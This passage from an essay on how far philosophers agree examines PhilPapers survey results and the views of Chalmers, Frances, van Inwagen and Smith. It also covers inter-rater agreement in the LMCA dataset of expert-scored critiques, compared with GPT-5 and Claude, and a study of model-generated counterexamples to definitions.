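| Consequentialism | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Virtue ethics | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Other | 32.3% | 38.0% |

The full 2020 results exclude people who skipped a question or didn't know the topic, and they count people who endorsed several answers under each one. On Newcomb's problem, 39% favoured two-boxing and 31% favoured one-boxing. About 40% of all respondents gave no answer to that question that the organisers could count. In ethics, 37% endorsed virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism.

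In one well-known case, philosophers' answers also depended on the order of the questions. Among those who chose one of the two listed answers, 89% said one should divert the trolley when that question and the one about pushing the man came in one order, and 78% said so when the order was reversed. Bourget and Chalmers tested nine other pairs of related questions and found no clear order effect, so the trolley cases may be unusual.

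### Have philosophers converged?

Chalmers uses the 2009 results to argue that, compared with mathematicians and natural scientists, philosophers haven't converged much on true answers to the big questions of their field, such as how the mind relates to the body. Convergence means that agreement increases over time, and Chalmers counts only questions that were big at the start of the period. Counting today's big questions would bias the result, since a question stays big partly because philosophers disagree about it.

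A single survey can't measure change, and Chalmers admits that a proper test would need similar surveys from 1809 and 1909, in philosophy and in the sciences. He instead compares progress on two lists of problems. David Hilbert set mathematicians 23 problems in 1900, and by the time Chalmers wrote, they had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Philosophers had not reached general agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*.

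Daniel Stoljar has a more optimistic reading, which Dellsén, Lawler and Norton describe in *Would Disagreement Undermine Progress?* He thinks philosophers did come to agree on many earlier big questions, but new questions now go by the same names. For example, he thinks there have been several mind–body problems and that philosophers have solved some of them. Dellsén and colleagues argue that a field can progress while its experts disagree, but that disagreement often makes it impossible to tell which developments are progress. The second problem is more serious for anyone grading philosophical work, because graders need to recognise good answers.

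Chalmers grants that philosophers have converged on many smaller claims, on negative claims (that some specific theory is false) and on conditional claims (that one view is true if another is). The standard example is that knowledge is more than justified true belief. Someone who happens to read the right time from a stopped clock, with good reason to trust it, has a justified true belief but doesn't seem to know the time.

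Even here, philosophers agree less than they tend to suppose. In 2020, 24% of the roughly 1,000 philosophers who answered a question on the analysis of knowledge accepted or leaned toward justified true belief. Some of them may think that a good enough account of justification rules out the lucky cases. Still, about a quarter of respondents dissented from a textbook example of consensus, so we should be careful with philosophers' estimates of what their colleagues agree on.

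Chalmers also ran an informal internet poll, asking philosophers for arguments that nearly everyone in the field thinks establish their conclusions. Most of the suggestions were arguments against fairly specific views, such as the organ-donation case against simple versions of utilitarianism. The critiques in LMCA are also arguments against something, so LMCA's raters may be judging the kind of argument philosophers agree about most readily. Raters who agree about critiques might agree less about arguments for a positive view.

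### Why arguments rarely settle the question

Chalmers attributes the lack of convergence among philosophers to the premises they argue from. Mathematicians begin with axioms and scientists with observations that hardly anyone disputes, but an argument for a strong philosophical conclusion nearly always has a premise that opponents can reject without much difficulty. Moore's reply to the sceptic is an example of such a rejection. Chalmers says that philosophers who meet an argument against their own view sometimes work backwards from its conclusion to find which premise they have to deny.

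Philosophical arguments usually lead to what Chalmers calls "sophisticated disagreement". Critics show that a theory has an unacceptable consequence, and its defenders move to a version that avoids it. For example, a utilitarian faced with the organ-donation case can adopt two-level utilitarianism, which tells people to follow ordinary moral rules in daily life because this has better results than calculating every time. The simple version loses support, but the broad theory survives. A critique can therefore refute its target completely and hardly change the answers to a survey question about consequentialism in general, while a score for the critique's strength would reflect the refutation.

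Chalmers doubts that many arguments together can produce agreement when one can't, since someone who can easily reject each argument can usually reject them all easily. Independent arguments should be harder to reject together than that, so his observation could mean either that the arguments overlap, with one denial answering several, or that philosophers change their minds less than they should.

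The reason the premises are so easy to deny is less clear. Chalmers considers seven explanations and thinks each may be partly right, but that even together they don't fully explain the pattern. If philosophers often disagree because they use words differently, defining the terms in the context should bring raters' argument scores closer together. But if they disagree because philosophical claims are too far from any data, raters have no better way to check a premise than the people arguing about it do.

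Chalmers also says that an argument has "dialectical power" if its premises have support that doesn't depend on the conclusion. Such an argument might persuade an undecided person, even though committed opponents will deny a premise. According to Chalmers, many philosophers can agree that an argument is good in this sense while disagreeing about whether it is ultimately persuasive. Argument scoring relies on a similar assumption. Chalmers had no scoring proposal to defend, but the paper offers no data on how often philosophers agree in this way.

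### What philosophers may agree on

Frances replies in *Extensive Philosophical Agreement and Progress* that philosophers agree on a great many substantive claims but overlook these claims because they spend their time on controversial ones. Frances sorts the agreed claims into three groups.

"Reasons" claims are about what counts for or against a view. One example is that presentism, the view that only present things exist, faces a serious challenge from the general theory of relativity. Another is that substance dualism, the view that the mind is a separate non-physical thing, has trouble explaining how mind and body interact.

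"Basic" claims are elementary truths that philosophers no longer notice, for example that a belief can be reasonable but false, or that nobody can know something false. Frances compares them to the fact that the earth is round, which is obvious now but still a substantive result.

People can agree on a conditional claim ("if X, then Y") without believing X or Y. For example, a philosopher who thinks knowledge doesn't exist may accept that if it does, some of it is a priori (independent of experience).

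Frances suspects that more than 90% of philosophers would accept each Basic claim on the list, and guesses that in almost every area of philosophy, a long list of Reasons claims would have similar support among experts in that area. Nobody has tested these guesses with a survey. The conditional claims are the least convincing. In one of Frances's examples, a philosopher accepts that if consequentialism is false, virtue ethics is true, but only because she already thinks deontology is false. A deontologist would reject the same conditional. Frances acknowledges that a conditional needs a lot in its "if" clause to win wide agreement, and the more it contains, the less we learn from the agreement about the original dispute.

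Frances attributes the disagreement in the PhilPapers results entirely to the choice of questions, and says that physicists could easily list thirty questions that divide them just as much. The choice of questions does affect a figure like 23 out of 30. But the survey includes several of the questions philosophers most want to answer, and Frances concedes that philosophers in 2015 rarely knew the answers to the questions that preoccupied philosophers in 1915. Physicists and biologists have a much better record of answering their old questions.

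Of the three groups, Reasons claims are the most like argument scores, but they are easier to agree on. Two raters can agree that relativity is a serious challenge to presentism while one gives the argument a strength of 0.3 and the other 0.9. In the 2020 survey, 18% of those who answered a question about the existence of past and future things accepted or leaned toward presentism. Presumably many of them know about the challenge and think they can meet it.

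### Convincing a neutral audience

Peter van Inwagen (2002), in *The Problem of Evil and the Argument from Evil*, proposes a test of whether a philosophical argument fails. An ideal proponent presents the argument to an ideal audience that is neutral about its conclusion, while an ideal critic points out its weaknesses. The argument fails if the proponent can't convince the audience, even with unlimited time.

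In *The Problem of Evil* (2005), van Inwagen applies this test to the argument that God can't exist because there is evil in the world. The debate takes place before listeners who are intelligent, well informed and eager to know the truth, and who don't care which side turns out to be right. Neither debater tries to convert the other, so only the audience has to find a premise acceptable. This standard is weaker than requiring an argument that nobody could resist. *A Critical Notice of The Problem of Evil* mentions Robert Nozick's youthful idea that an adequate argument would kill anyone who understood its premises and still refused its conclusion.

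Van Inwagen nevertheless concludes that no argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion passes, because the critic has the easier task. To answer the argument from evil, for example, the critic doesn't have to prove that God has a good reason for allowing evil, only describe one that the audience can't rule out. He also takes disagreement among actual philosophers as evidence that no argument would convert every ideal agnostic. *Are There any Successful Philosophical Arguments?* disputes both the test and this inference. Chalmers likewise thinks that human beings are too far from ideal for their disagreements to show how ideal listeners would respond.

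A test that every argument fails doesn't help distinguish better arguments from worse ones. *Evil and Philosophical Failure* makes a similar complaint and suggests looking for a standard that some arguments would meet, at least to a degree. An argument that triples the odds on its conclusion would take an agnostic from 50% to 75%, which is a large change but may not be enough for belief. It could therefore fail van Inwagen's test, as would an argument that changed nothing. The neutral audience is still useful for scoring, because a rater can ask how far an argument should move someone undecided, whatever the rater's own view.

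### Asking the same people about arguments and verdicts

Two pairs of questions in the 2020 PhilPapers survey come close to comparing agreement on arguments with agreement on verdicts. In one pair, nearly 80% of respondents accepted or leaned toward the view that there is an external world and that scepticism about it is wrong. But when the organisers asked which response to this scepticism is strongest, the most popular answers were that belief in an external world is justified on practical grounds (23%) and that an external world best explains our experience (22%).

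The pattern was similar for religion. Atheism had 67% support and theism 19%, but respondents were widely split over which argument for theism is strongest. The largest group, 21%, chose the cosmological argument, that the existence of the universe implies a cause or ground for it. The next largest, 18%, chose the argument from design.

On these topics, philosophers agreed more about the verdict than about which argument was best. This gives some reason to doubt that arguments are generally easier to agree on, but it isn't a direct test. Respondents had more ways to disagree about the best argument, which they chose from five or six options, than about the verdict, which had only two or three. Two people whose scores for each argument were nearly the same could still choose different favourites. The groups answering about arguments and verdicts were also not identical, because many respondents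 had volunteered to answer the extra questions.

Other researchers have asked philosophers about both their religious beliefs and their evaluations of particular arguments. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) cites two studies from 2016 in which theists were more favourable to arguments for God's existence and atheists to arguments against it. But there seems to be no survey that compares how closely the same philosophers agree on verdicts with how closely they agree on the strength of individual arguments.

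### When agreement is a sign of truth

Even perfect agreement on arguments might reflect only shared habits. *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress* (Smith, 2024) uses Condorcet's jury theorem to ask when agreement among philosophers is evidence of truth. Smith thinks philosophers may be independent enough for the theorem to apply because, although they read one another's work, they don't usually adopt a view just because a prominent colleague holds it.

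Smith sees a bigger problem with the theorem's other condition, that voters are right more than half the time on average. People tend to judge evidence in ways that favour what they already believe, so philosophers who start with the wrong answer will often keep it. If most start with the wrong answer, the majority will probably be wrong. We would have to know the answers already to find out which questions are like this. Smith concludes that agreement among philosophers generally gives us no reason to believe what they agree on. But anyone with some independent confidence that philosophical reasoning does better than chance can still treat a majority as weak evidence.

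Training can also shape the starting point. Smith cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that most of his contemporaries at Oxford accepted the distinction between analytic truths, which are true by meaning alone, and synthetic ones, while most of those educated at Harvard didn't. A panel from either university would have agreed closely, but at least one of the two panels would have been wrong. The choice of specialists can matter even more. Among 2020 respondents who chose theism or atheism, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion were theists, compared with 17% of everyone else. The survey can't show whether studying religion makes philosophers theists or theists choose to study religion.

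Smith is more hopeful about narrow questions, because people are less likely to already have strong convictions about them. One of Smith's examples is whether the consequence argument against compatibilism is sound. Compatibilists think we could have free will even if earlier events determined everything we do. The argument is that in such a world our actions would follow from the distant past and the laws of nature, and since neither is up to us, our actions wouldn't be up to us either.

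Many people have an opinion about free will before they study philosophy, but few have one about this argument. A sound argument has a true conclusion, so the 59% of philosophers who favoured compatibilism in 2020 can't consistently call this one sound. They can still call it a strong argument whose weak point is hard to find.

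## Expert ratings of critiques in the LMCA dataset

The PhilPapers surveys show which views philosophers hold, but not how strong they think a particular objection is. LMCA contains scores for individual objections. Several people have rated the same critique of a position from 0 to 1 using the same written rubric, so their scores show how closely they can agree about arguments on conceptual questions. However, most of the scores come from one person, and the other main raters are her colleagues.

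### How the team built the dataset

The paper describes a version of the LMCA dataset with 951 critiques of 442 positions and 1,458 ratings. By August 2026, Cooper and colleagues had expanded the dataset to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. They have published detailed agreement figures only for the smaller version, so the numbers below are for that version unless they have a later date.

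The positions cover AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and other topics. The team adapted 168 of them from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums. Language models wrote most of the text in another 68. The rest came from volunteers' philosophy coursework (41), other datasets (28) and the team's own writing (27).

Language models also wrote about half of the critiques. To find difficult ones, the team generated a large number and had its best model judges rate them. It then shortlisted critiques on which the judges disagreed, along with some that they rated highly, rightly or wrongly, and made the final selection by hand. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* points out that the weak model-written critiques in LMCA therefore tend to be ones that model judges overrate, though it describes the effect as fairly small. If critiques that mislead models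 are also hard for people, this selection would make human agreement lower than on a random sample.

Raters give their first ratings without seeing anyone else's. They also can't see where a critique came from, though the source was visible for some early ratings. But Cooper and colleagues admit that it is often obvious when a language model wrote the text, so a rater who expects machine-written critiques to be bad could still mark them down. The long critiques that the team wrote also have a recognisable style and are almost always strong.

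A short critique of a short position takes about 5 to 15 minutes to rate. Emery Cooper, the paper's first author, rated 946 of the 951 critiques. Caspar Oesterheld rated 211, Alexander Kastner 130, Linh Chi Nguyen 103, Lukas Gloor 43 and Lukas Finnveden 25. Many of these ratings are of the same critiques, so Cooper is the only rater for at least 600. In the August 2026 version, Cooper had rated all but 16 critiques. LMCA is therefore mostly a record of one person's judgement, and the other ratings help show how far her colleagues share it.

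When two raters differ widely, they discuss the critique. A rater who has overlooked something, such as a possible reading of the position, can add a new rating, but the dataset keeps the original. Cooper also rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from the strongest model judges.

### The seven scores

Centrality depends on which claims a critique attacks. Suppose someone argues that Z is 75% likely because X and Y each independently have a 50% chance of being true, and either would be enough for Z. Refuting X would lower the probability of Z to 50%, a fall of one third, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about 1/3. A critique that attacks both has a centrality of 1. The score is the same whether the critique succeeds or fails, and whether the critic calls X false or only doubtful.

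A critique with a strength of 0.5 leaves the claims it attacks about half as credible as before. Only arguments about the issue itself count, so telling a dualist that most philosophers reject dualism earns a strength of 0. Complaints that would fit almost any position, such as "does not justify its claims", also generally get 0. Adding bad arguments to a good one usually doesn't reduce the credit for the good one, so the rater has to look for any good argument in a critique, even if nine tenths of it is wrong.

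The correctness score is the proportion of the critique that is true, with more weight on the statements that matter most to the critique. It covers errors that the strength score does not count. A critique can be entirely correct but irrelevant, or can refute its target despite containing a false example.

Clarity measures how well a patient reader can determine exactly what the critique means. A dense but rigorous proof gets a 1. The dataset includes this score partly because research on debates between AI systems has shown that a debater can hide a flaw in an argument so tangled that no one can find it.

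Dead weight is the share of the text that neither argues nor clarifies anything. A typical example is a remark that the position ignores the complexities of the issue, when the critique doesn't name any. Bad arguments and long-winded explanations don't count as dead weight.

The single-issue score records whether a critique makes one point or several independent ones. It describes the critique and isn't a mark of quality.

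For the overall score, raters start from centrality multiplied by strength and adjust for insight, clarity, errors and padding. Good writing and insight might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6, while a perfect refutation written in confused, error-filled text might get only 0.5. The overall score therefore mixes the force of an argument with the quality of its presentation. This matters for the published results because Epoch AI reports how well models match the experts' overall scores.

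### Why centrality and strength belong together

The product of the two scores measures how much a critique damages a position, which neither score can do alone. A position loses a quarter of its credibility if a critique completely refutes a claim that provides a quarter of its support (0.25 × 1 = 0.25). It loses the same amount if a critique weakens by a quarter the one claim on which everything depends (1 × 0.25 = 0.25).

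Using the product of centrality and strength also helps in practice, because raters often can't tell which claim a critique is attacking. Suppose a critic says that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, is bad because it fails some "extremely important" criterion. Suppose also that it does fail the criterion, but the criterion isn't important. One rater might think the critique unsuccessfully attacks the whole case for approval voting, and give it high centrality and low strength. Another might think it successfully attacks only the claim that approval voting meets the criterion, and give it low centrality and high strength. The two raters agree about the critique, and the product should be about the same for both.

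This happened with a real critique in LMCA, which argues that approval voting forces people to vote strategically. Cooper rated its centrality 0.50 and its strength 0.67, while Finnveden rated them 0.34 and 0.94. Multiplying each rater's two scores gives 0.34 for Cooper and 0.32 for Finnveden, and both gave the critique 0.35 overall. The product doesn't remove every difference, since Oesterheld's scores multiply to only 0.21. Cooper and colleagues found the ambiguity so common that they don't try to settle disagreements about centrality or strength separately.

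### Imagining that the position is convincing

Under the rubric, raters imagine that they found the position compelling before they read the critique, then judge by what proportion the critique should reduce their confidence. A product of 0.25 means a fall from full belief to 75%. A utilitarian and an opponent should therefore score an objection to utilitarianism from the same starting point. Raters must also imagine that they have never heard the objection, so a famous refutation keeps its full score even though it would no longer change their minds.

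This is a simple way to remove a rater's prior, but the starting point isn't well defined. Under Bayes' theorem, no evidence can lower a probability of exactly 1, so raters have to imagine someone who is convinced but not certain. An objection that cuts the odds to a third of their value takes someone from 0.90 to 0.75, a fall of 17%, but takes someone from 0.99 only to 0.97, a fall of 2%. Two raters who agree completely about the objection could therefore give it different strengths because they imagined different levels of initial confidence.

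Imagining belief in a position also leaves the rater's other beliefs in place, such as a view about how far to trust moral intuitions.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers accept Hume's law, which says that purely descriptive premises never entail a conclusion about what ought to be. One LMCA position claims to refute it with this argument:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
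2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is logically valid, and both premises appear to be descriptive, since one is a claim about what somebody believes and the other is the claim that her beliefs are true.

Two critiques in LMCA begin with the same sentence, which says that the argument is valid but doesn't get from "is" to "ought". One then mistakenly claims that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Premise 1 only reports a belief without endorsing it, as a historian does when writing that villagers believed in witches.

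The other critique objects to premise 2. The argument works only if premise 2 implies that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes we ought to do something, we ought to do it. That is a claim about what we ought to do, so the argument already has an "ought" among its premises.

The raters scored the critiques as follows, in the order Oesterheld, Cooper, Nguyen:

| | Objection to premise 1 | Objection to premise 2 |
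|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Strength | 0, 0, 0.10 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness | 0.20, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Overall | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

Both critiques conclude that the argument fails to bridge the gap, so the raters could distinguish them only by their reasons.

The correctness scores are less careful than the rest. Cooper and Nguyen gave the first critique a correctness of 0, which under the rubric means that every statement in it is wrong. But one of its statements, that the argument is valid, also appears in the second critique, which they scored as entirely correct. Nguyen also combined a correctness of 0 with a strength of 0.10, which the rubric does not allow.

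The perfect scores for the second critique also depend on Hume's law, which philosophers still dispute. Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* lists 19 philosophers who have endorsed or defended some form of the law and 13 who have rejected some form of it. Arthur Prior and Elizabeth Anscombe are on both lists. Someone who rejects the law could insist that premise 2 describes how reliable Aunt Dahlia is, whatever her beliefs are about, and would then give the second critique much less than 1.

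An abstract for the Australasian Association of Philosophy conference (AAP, 2026) defends the law against a counterexample from Mark Nelson, one of the opponents on Russell's list. Its defense resembles the second critique, arguing that the "ought" in Nelson's premises is used, not merely quoted. But it also says that whether his argument is valid depends on what truth is, and it answers him separately on two theories of truth. The LMCA critique does neither, and a specialist might want some of this before calling the refutation complete.

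### A single number for disagreement

To compare two sets of ratings, Cooper and colleagues use what they call a custom weighted loss. In the formula below, Δ means the absolute difference between two raters' scores on a critique:

loss = 0.5 Δ(overall) + 0.2 Δ(centrality × strength) + 0.1 Δ(clarity) + 0.1 Δ(correctness) + 0.05 Δ(dead weight) + 0.05 Δ(single issue)

Identical ratings give a loss of 0, and the largest possible loss is 1. One of the two raters serves as the reference. If the reference rater rates the critique's clarity below 0.5, the loss is just the average of Δ(overall) and Δ(clarity), because the other scores mean little when the rater couldn't understand the critique.

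On the failed objection to Aunt Dahlia's premise 1, Oesterheld and Cooper differ only on correctness, by 0.2, so their loss is 0.02. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 accepted the objection, rating it 0.9 for strength, 0.9 overall and 1 for correctness, and matched Cooper on everything else. Its loss against her is therefore 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73.

The table shows the average loss of three raters against Cooper's first ratings. For comparison, it includes the loss of OpenAI's GPT-5, the best model at the time, on the same critiques:

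| Rater | Critiques also rated by Cooper | Rater's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

The margins of error are about 0.02 to 0.03. If two raters differed by 0.2 on both the overall score and the product and agreed on everything else, their loss would be 0.14, close to Oesterheld's figure. A difference of 0.2 is noticeable, but the raters would seldom disagree about whether a critique was good or bad.

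A low average loss doesn't prove that raters can tell good critiques from bad ones. The average overall score in LMCA is only a bit above 0.3, so someone who gave every critique 0.3 without reading it would never be far off on the weak ones. When the team used squared error on the overall score, only a few of the best models beat this kind of constant guess. The paper doesn't report the custom loss for a constant guess, so it is hard to say how good a loss of 0.139 is.

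The correlation figures are more informative here, because guessing the same rating every time can't produce a correlation. An ideal judge's estimated score of about 85 on the 2026 version corresponds to a correlation of 0.85 with the human ratings. If the raters' errors are independent and most critiques have only one rating, two raters' scores would correlate at about 0.85², or 0.72. They would rank the critiques in broadly the same order, with a fair amount of noise.

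### Fifty-two critiques and eight hours of discussion

The team also ran a more intensive test on 52 randomly chosen critiques of 19 positions. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner rated all of them, Gloor rated the first 43 and Finnveden the first 23. Cooper didn't know which critiques were in the test, but the others usually did. After rating independently, they discussed their differences for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and then further in writing. They were told to change a rating only because of a consideration about the critique itself, never just because others disagreed.

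Cooper and colleagues then compared each rater's scores with the average of everyone's final scores. The table shows the lowest and highest loss among the raters:

| Loss against the average final rating | All 52 critiques | The 23 that all six people rated |
|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.081 to 0.127 | 0.064 to 0.149 |
| Final ratings | 0.058 to 0.069 | 0.044 to 0.065 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 | 0.153 |

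The raters' final scores were close together. Their first ratings were more uneven, and on the 23 critiques that everyone rated, the first ratings of the rater furthest from the final average were hardly closer to it than GPT-5's. The margins of error on so few critiques are wide (up to 0.07 for the first ratings), so that comparison could easily come out differently on another sample. The figures also slightly favour the human raters, because the average includes their final scores but not GPT-5's.

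Discussion can make raters agree more because they notice mistakes or because they want to agree. Cooper's ratings give some evidence for the first explanation. She rechecked most of them before she saw anyone else's, and her loss fell from 0.123 to 0.077 before the meetings began. She could consult the verdicts of model judges while rechecking, but the team thought the rechecking itself helped far more. Even after the discussions, no rater's loss was below 0.058 on the full set, so most of her improvement came from rechecking. Some of the original differences were probably mistakes that a second reading would catch.

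The raters may still have conformed to one another in the meetings, since an instruction to ignore social pressure doesn't guarantee that people will. Cooper had rated nearly the whole dataset, and the others may have unintentionally deferred to her, which would move the final average toward her rechecked scores and make them look more accurate. A better test would be to have two groups discuss the same critiques separately, then compare their final scores. Groups that were correcting mistakes should reach similar scores, while groups that were merely conforming might not.

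Most of the large disagreements shrank until no two raters were more than 0.3 apart, which is still a wide gap on a scale from 0 to 1. But in one example, raters who held opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was correct came to agree closely on the critique's strength. This is the result to expect if the case for scoring arguments is right, and it is the only one of its kind that the paper reports from the test.

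Three disagreements remained large. In one, the raters had read the text differently and still found each other's readings implausible. The other two concerned freedom and housing.

### Freedom, housing quotas and the limits of discussion

The position on freedom is that being poor or lacking an ability makes people less able to use their freedom but not less free, because nobody is unfree unless someone else has actively interfered with them. The critique compares two people who have no legs. One was born without them, and the other lost them just after birth to a government that removes the legs of randomly chosen babies. Both have lived with the same limitation for almost their entire lives, and neither could have prevented it. According to the critique, it would be odd to call the first person free to walk and the second unfree, so freedom must depend on people's situation and not on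 how they got there.

The position on housing is that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, using public-housing quotas and, if these fail, relocating households with fair compensation. The argument is that where people live determines their access to schools, transport and credit, so mixing would slow the build-up of unequal wealth. The critique is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live, which planners shouldn't override even for the sake of equality.

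All four raters gave both critiques a centrality of 1, but they disagreed about strength:

| | Cooper | Kastner | Nguyen | Oesterheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom, strength | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Freedom, overall | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Housing, strength | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Housing, overall | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

Some raters being stricter than others doesn't explain this, since Oesterheld gave the highest strength in one case and the lowest in the other. In both cases, the loss between the two raters who were furthest apart is about 0.40, nearly three times the average loss between Oesterheld and Cooper.

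The freedom critique is an intuition pump, an example meant to draw out a particular reaction. The raters disagreed about how compelling it is. It can't be very compelling to someone who already holds the view under attack, because on that view what matters is that the government took something from one of these people and nobody took anything from the other. Asking raters to imagine being convinced of the position doesn't settle this, because they could imagine a believer who finds the example compelling or one who doesn't. Under the rubric, raters score the correctness of claims about what is intuitive by combining their own reaction with a guess about the average person's, and they have to decide how to weigh the two.

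The raters disagreed about the housing critique because they weren't sure how much of it was "priced in". A point is priced in if it is compatible with the position and so obvious that anyone who wrote the position would already know it. Under the rubric, for example, a critique should get a strength of 0 if it answers a policy proposal by saying that the policy might have downsides, without naming one.

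The critique may add little, because anyone who proposes relocating households must know that some would rather stay, and the offer of compensation suggests that the author has thought about this. But the position gives no reason why equality should outweigh people's choice of where to live, and a reader who found the proposal attractive might well change their mind when reminded of that choice. Both readings are reasonable. The critique also asserts that autonomy comes first without arguing for it, and under the rubric, critiques that express disagreement without giving a reason should get low scores.

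### What raters disagree about most

According to Cooper and colleagues, differences of interpretation caused far more trouble in disagreements about philosophical arguments than differences in intuitions or moral priorities, and disagreements about what a critique meant were probably the hardest to resolve.

Positions can be unclear too, even when their author is available. One position is a blog post by Oesterheld about self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about who or where in the world one is. The raters debated whether Oesterheld was arguing only that these beliefs still matter to pragmatists, or also trying to make pragmatism itself more appealing. A critique of the pragmatist principle at the start of the post is much more central on the second reading.

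When a critique was vague, the raters had to decide how much credit to give for a good argument that it only hinted at. A knowledgeable rater may fill in the missing steps without noticing. The problem is worse with critiques written by language models, which sometimes follow a correct sentence with one that shows a misunderstanding of it. The raters disagreed about how much credit the correct sentence deserves, and about how much detail a critique needs to count as a refutation.

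The rubric handles some of this with rules. Raters should read texts fairly literally, so the claim that one voting system is harder to manipulate than another doesn't count as a claim that it is better. If a position has several plausible readings, raters should give extra weight to the one on which the critique does worst. These rules help raters agree, but a rubric more generous to critics could have produced equally good agreement on different scores. Agreement under the rubric is therefore much stronger evidence that the scores are reliable than that they are valid.

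Raters can also disagree about how much background knowledge to assume. One position in the dataset is that choosing a deaf embryo during fertility treatment is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. A critique of it appeals to person-affecting views (roughly, the idea that an act can be wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off). The deaf child isn't worse off, since with a different choice that child would never have existed. Many people find such views intuitive, so the critique seems fairly strong at first. But philosophers have serious objections to these views, including that someone who holds them may accept a series of bets that is sure to lose money. A rater who takes these objections into account will give the critique a lower score. The team tried to balance the two approaches, but its members didn't always agree on how.

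Cooper and colleagues see these problems as support for their claim that arguments are easier to judge in context. If a position spelled out what its author already knew and which replies were being considered, raters wouldn't have to guess what the position had already taken into account or what knowledge to assume. That is plausible, particularly for the housing and deafness cases. The team hasn't reported a direct test, which would add the missing context to some positions, have new raters score the critiques, and check whether their scores were closer together.

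Scores in the middle of the scale were hard to settle even when the raters understood a text in the same way. Between about 0.2 and 0.8, they sometimes found no concrete reason for differences of less than 0.3. Near the ends of the scale, they could usually explain even the difference between 0.01 and 0.1. So raters are better at recognising a complete failure or a complete refutation than at judging how far a reasonable objection succeeds. Since most well-known objections in philosophy are of this reasonable kind, the average agreement over the whole dataset, which includes many very weak critiques, may overstate how well people would agree about them.

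### Verdicts that come back in, and a missing comparison

For some critiques, the rater has to judge the disputed claim itself. A position may depend explicitly on the claim that God exists, or that one should take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, and the critique may do little except deny that claim. In scoring the critique's strength, the rater is then more or less answering the disputed question. Cooper and colleagues found that this caused much less disagreement than interpretation did, but they acknowledge that other raters might have had a different experience.

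The raters, Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner, all work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and helped to create the dataset. If they happen to agree about God or Newcomb's problem, they might agree about a critique because of that shared view, and readers couldn't tell this from the scores. A panel of theologians and atheists, or of one-boxers and two-boxers, would be a harder test. The dataset isn't public, but researchers can ask Redwood for access.

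The team also measured agreement only on arguments, though the claim is that people agree more about arguments than about verdicts. The team didn't ask the raters how likely they thought each position was to be true, and for many positions they might have agreed on that as well. For example, all three raters of the Aunt Dahlia critiques may have been certain from the start that the argument was a trick. In that case, judging the critiques separately didn't make agreement any easier to reach.

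Cooper and colleagues conclude that their results fit the view that rating arguments instead of conclusions can make judgements substantially less subjective. The results would also fit the view that six people with similar training agree about most things. To tell the two apart, raters would have to give a probability for each position's conclusion before reading the critiques. The team could then check whether the raters differed more on those probabilities than on the strength of the objections.

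## Other studies in which people rated reasoning

Five people who rated counterexamples to definitions agreed with each other much less than the LMCA team did about longer critiques. This may be surprising, because a counterexample is one of the simplest kinds of critique, and a rater only has to check one case against one definition. In Plato's *Republic*, for example, Cephalus thinks justice means paying back what one owes. Socrates asks about a friend who lends you weapons, goes mad and then wants them back. If returning them wouldn't be just, the definition is wrong.

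### Counterexamples to definitions

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) started with simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as "friend" and "to lie". One copy of a language model wrote a counterexample, another copy repaired the definition, and the cycle repeated. Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students then judged 60 counterexamples by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They called a counterexample valid if the definition wrongly included or excluded the case. They called it invalid if the definition already gave the right answer, or if the case was too confused or unrealistic to test the definition. They also scored each counterexample's importance from 1 to 5.

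Pairs of raters gave the same verdict on 57% to 78% of the counterexamples, with a kappa between 0.10 and 0.38. The pair who agreed on 78% had a kappa of only 0.34. The raters accepted 32% of the counterexamples on average, while Opus accepted 60% of them. Of the 300 individual human verdicts, 108 differed from Opus's, and in 96 of these the person rejected a counterexample that Opus accepted.

All five people and Opus agreed that a stressed professional who plays poker without enjoying it is a counterexample to the definition "A game is an activity done for fun", because poker is still a game. Another counterexample relied on children's make-believe with no fixed rules being a game. Four people denied that it was, and the fifth thought it plausible. Opus accepted it and said that make-believe counts as a game in developmental psychology, game theory and ordinary usage. The appeal to game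 theory is weak, since game theorists use "game" as a technical term for situations in which people's choices affect one another.

Opus was far more lenient than the human raters, but it agreed with them about counterexamples no less than they agreed with each other. Its average kappa with the five individual raters was 0.33, compared with 0.27 between pairs of people. Its kappa with the human majority was higher, at 0.42, partly because a majority verdict is less noisy than one person's. With only 60 items, these differences could easily be due to chance.

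Repairing the definitions did little to improve them. In chains of 50 rounds that mixed models from three companies, the definitions grew from an average of 11 words to 95, but Opus's ratings of their accuracy stopped rising after two rounds. By the end, Opus accepted only 9% of the new counterexamples, and people would probably have accepted fewer.

### Why agreement looks lower than in LMCA

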